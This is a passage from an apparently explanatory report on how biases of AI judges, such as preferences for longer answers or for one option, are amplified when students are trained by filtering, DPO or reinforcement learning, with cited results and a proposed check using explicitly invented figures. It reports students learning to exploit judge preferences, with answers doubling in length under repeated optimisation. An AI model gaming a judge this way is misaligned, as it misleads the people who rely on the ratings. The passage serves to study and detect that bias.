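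### Selecting once and optimising repeatedly

One round of filtering left answers about the same length, while reinforcement learning more than doubled their length under several judges. This is probably partly because a filter can only select from answers that already exist. The invented judge's picks were only 16% longer than the pool, and training a student to imitate them should not make its answers much longer than that.

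In reinforcement learning, the student writes new answers after every update, so each step starts from the longer answers that the previous step encouraged. Five rounds that each added 16% would roughly double the length. The GPT-4o-mini student's answers grew 2.4 times as long in 100 steps, an average increase of less than 1% per step, which is too small to notice by checking a single step.

Preference pairs can exaggerate a difference even without new answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on answers with different numbers of bold section headings. They either fine-tuned it on the answers or used DPO on pairs, then counted the headings in its replies to new prompts:

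| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

No answer in the fourth row's training data had more than three headings, but the student learned to produce 81, making almost every word a heading. DPO rewards the difference between the two answers in a pair, and nothing in the pair limits the number of headings. Fine-tuning on the same three-heading answers instead moved the student towards three headings. Fine-tuning can also overshoot, though by much less, as the result for nine headings shows.

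The last row is good evidence for pairing candidates of the same kind. When both answers had the same number of headings, the number the student used hardly changed. But these pairs differed consistently in only one feature. In ordinary preference data many features vary at once, so a difference in any one of them should have a weaker effect.

The filtering and reinforcement learning studies also differ in ways unrelated to repetition. The filtering study trained on general instructions, while the reinforcement learning study trained on medical questions whose rubrics may reward thoroughness. The filtering study also used LoRA for all its students, and LoRA alone kept answers short in the reinforcement learning study. A proper test of the explanation would need to keep the judge, prompts and student the same and change only the training method.

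### When better-rated data don't help

Removing a bias can make the selected data look better to a fixed judge without improving the student. Ha Xuan and colleagues compared five ways of selecting 64 synthetic examples for news and sentiment classification in their four languages. They added each selection to the same 64 human-labelled examples and trained a small classifier. Its macro-F1, the average over classes of a score that combines precision and recall, needs no judge. These are averages over the eight combinations of task and language:

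| How the pipeline selected examples | Labels the judge accepted | Student's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| First 64 generated | 76.7% | 0.167 |
| Highest quality score from a judge | 89.0% | 0.202 |
| Quality, complexity and diversity | 86.9% | 0.128 |
| Audit filter, then random choice | 83.6% | 0.133 |
| Audit filter, then ranking | 90.4% | 0.163 |

The audit filter checked for overlap with the test data, for superficial clues to the label, and for whether changing the content changed the label. Combined with ranking, it produced the set that the judge rated most accurate, but training on that set gave no better student than training on the first 64 examples generated. The rank correlation between judged accuracy and macro-F1 within each of the eight combinations averaged 0.04, with four correlations positive and four negative.

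Ha Xuan and colleagues suggest that strict filtering removes examples the classifier needs. Their data also fit another explanation, that the bad examples left after filtering may have hurt the classifier. Relative to unfiltered data, the filter with ranking did worst on the two Amharic tasks, where 61% and 41% of the examples it kept still failed the audit's own thresholds, apparently because too few had passed to fill the 64 places.

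The macro-F1 scores are also very low. On a three-way task with equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 0.167. On three of the eight combinations, nearly all the classifiers got identical scores, which suggests that they had learned very little. The team trained each classifier only once, and both confidence intervals comparing a selection rule with the first 64 examples include zero. These results are weak evidence that cleaner data fail to help. They give better support for measuring the student directly, since a 14-point rise in judged accuracy was almost no help in predicting the training results.

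### A minimal check

For the dilemmas, a team can build three training sets of equal size from the same items. One contains a random candidate from each item's full pool, another the judge's top choice, and the third the choice after correction. The team should use the same training method as the pipeline, because fine-tuning could hide a problem that DPO would magnify. Each student then answers new dilemmas, and a program records the option chosen, whether the answer is valid, and the answer's length.

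The team also needs a measure of quality that involves no judge. Some of the new dilemmas could state a rule that settles the matter, such as a company policy on who must hear about false timesheets first. If the correct option is A in half of these and B in the other half, a student can't do well just by favouring one option. Invented results might look like this:

| Student trained on | Chose B | Valid | Median words | Correct where a rule applies |
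|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidates | 52% | 91% | 110 | 71% |
| Judge's selection | 68% | 89% | 127 | 74% |
| Corrected selection | 53% | 98% | 112 | 74% |

Here the student learned the judge's preferences for B and for length, and the correction removed them. If the corrected student had scored 71% in the last column, the correction might also have removed any gain from the judge's selection.

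Changes in behaviour are much easier to detect than changes in quality. With 500 dilemmas per student, the 16-point difference in choosing B is more than five standard errors, while the 3-point difference in correct answers is about one standard error. Detecting that 3-point difference with 80% probability would take around 3,500 questions per student if the two students' errors were independent, and somewhat fewer if both tend to fail on the same questions. A small team may therefore be able to show that a correction worked but be unable to rule out that it made the student's answers less accurate.

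Training runs also vary by chance. Kim and Choi learned almost nothing from a single pair of runs, so each training set needs several students trained with different random seeds. Training on two separate random selections shows how much results vary under the same selection rule.

If the pipeline repeats its selection, the team should run the check after every round and compare each student with both the previous model and the original. A 3% increase in answer length per round is easy to dismiss, but after 24 rounds the answers are about twice as long.
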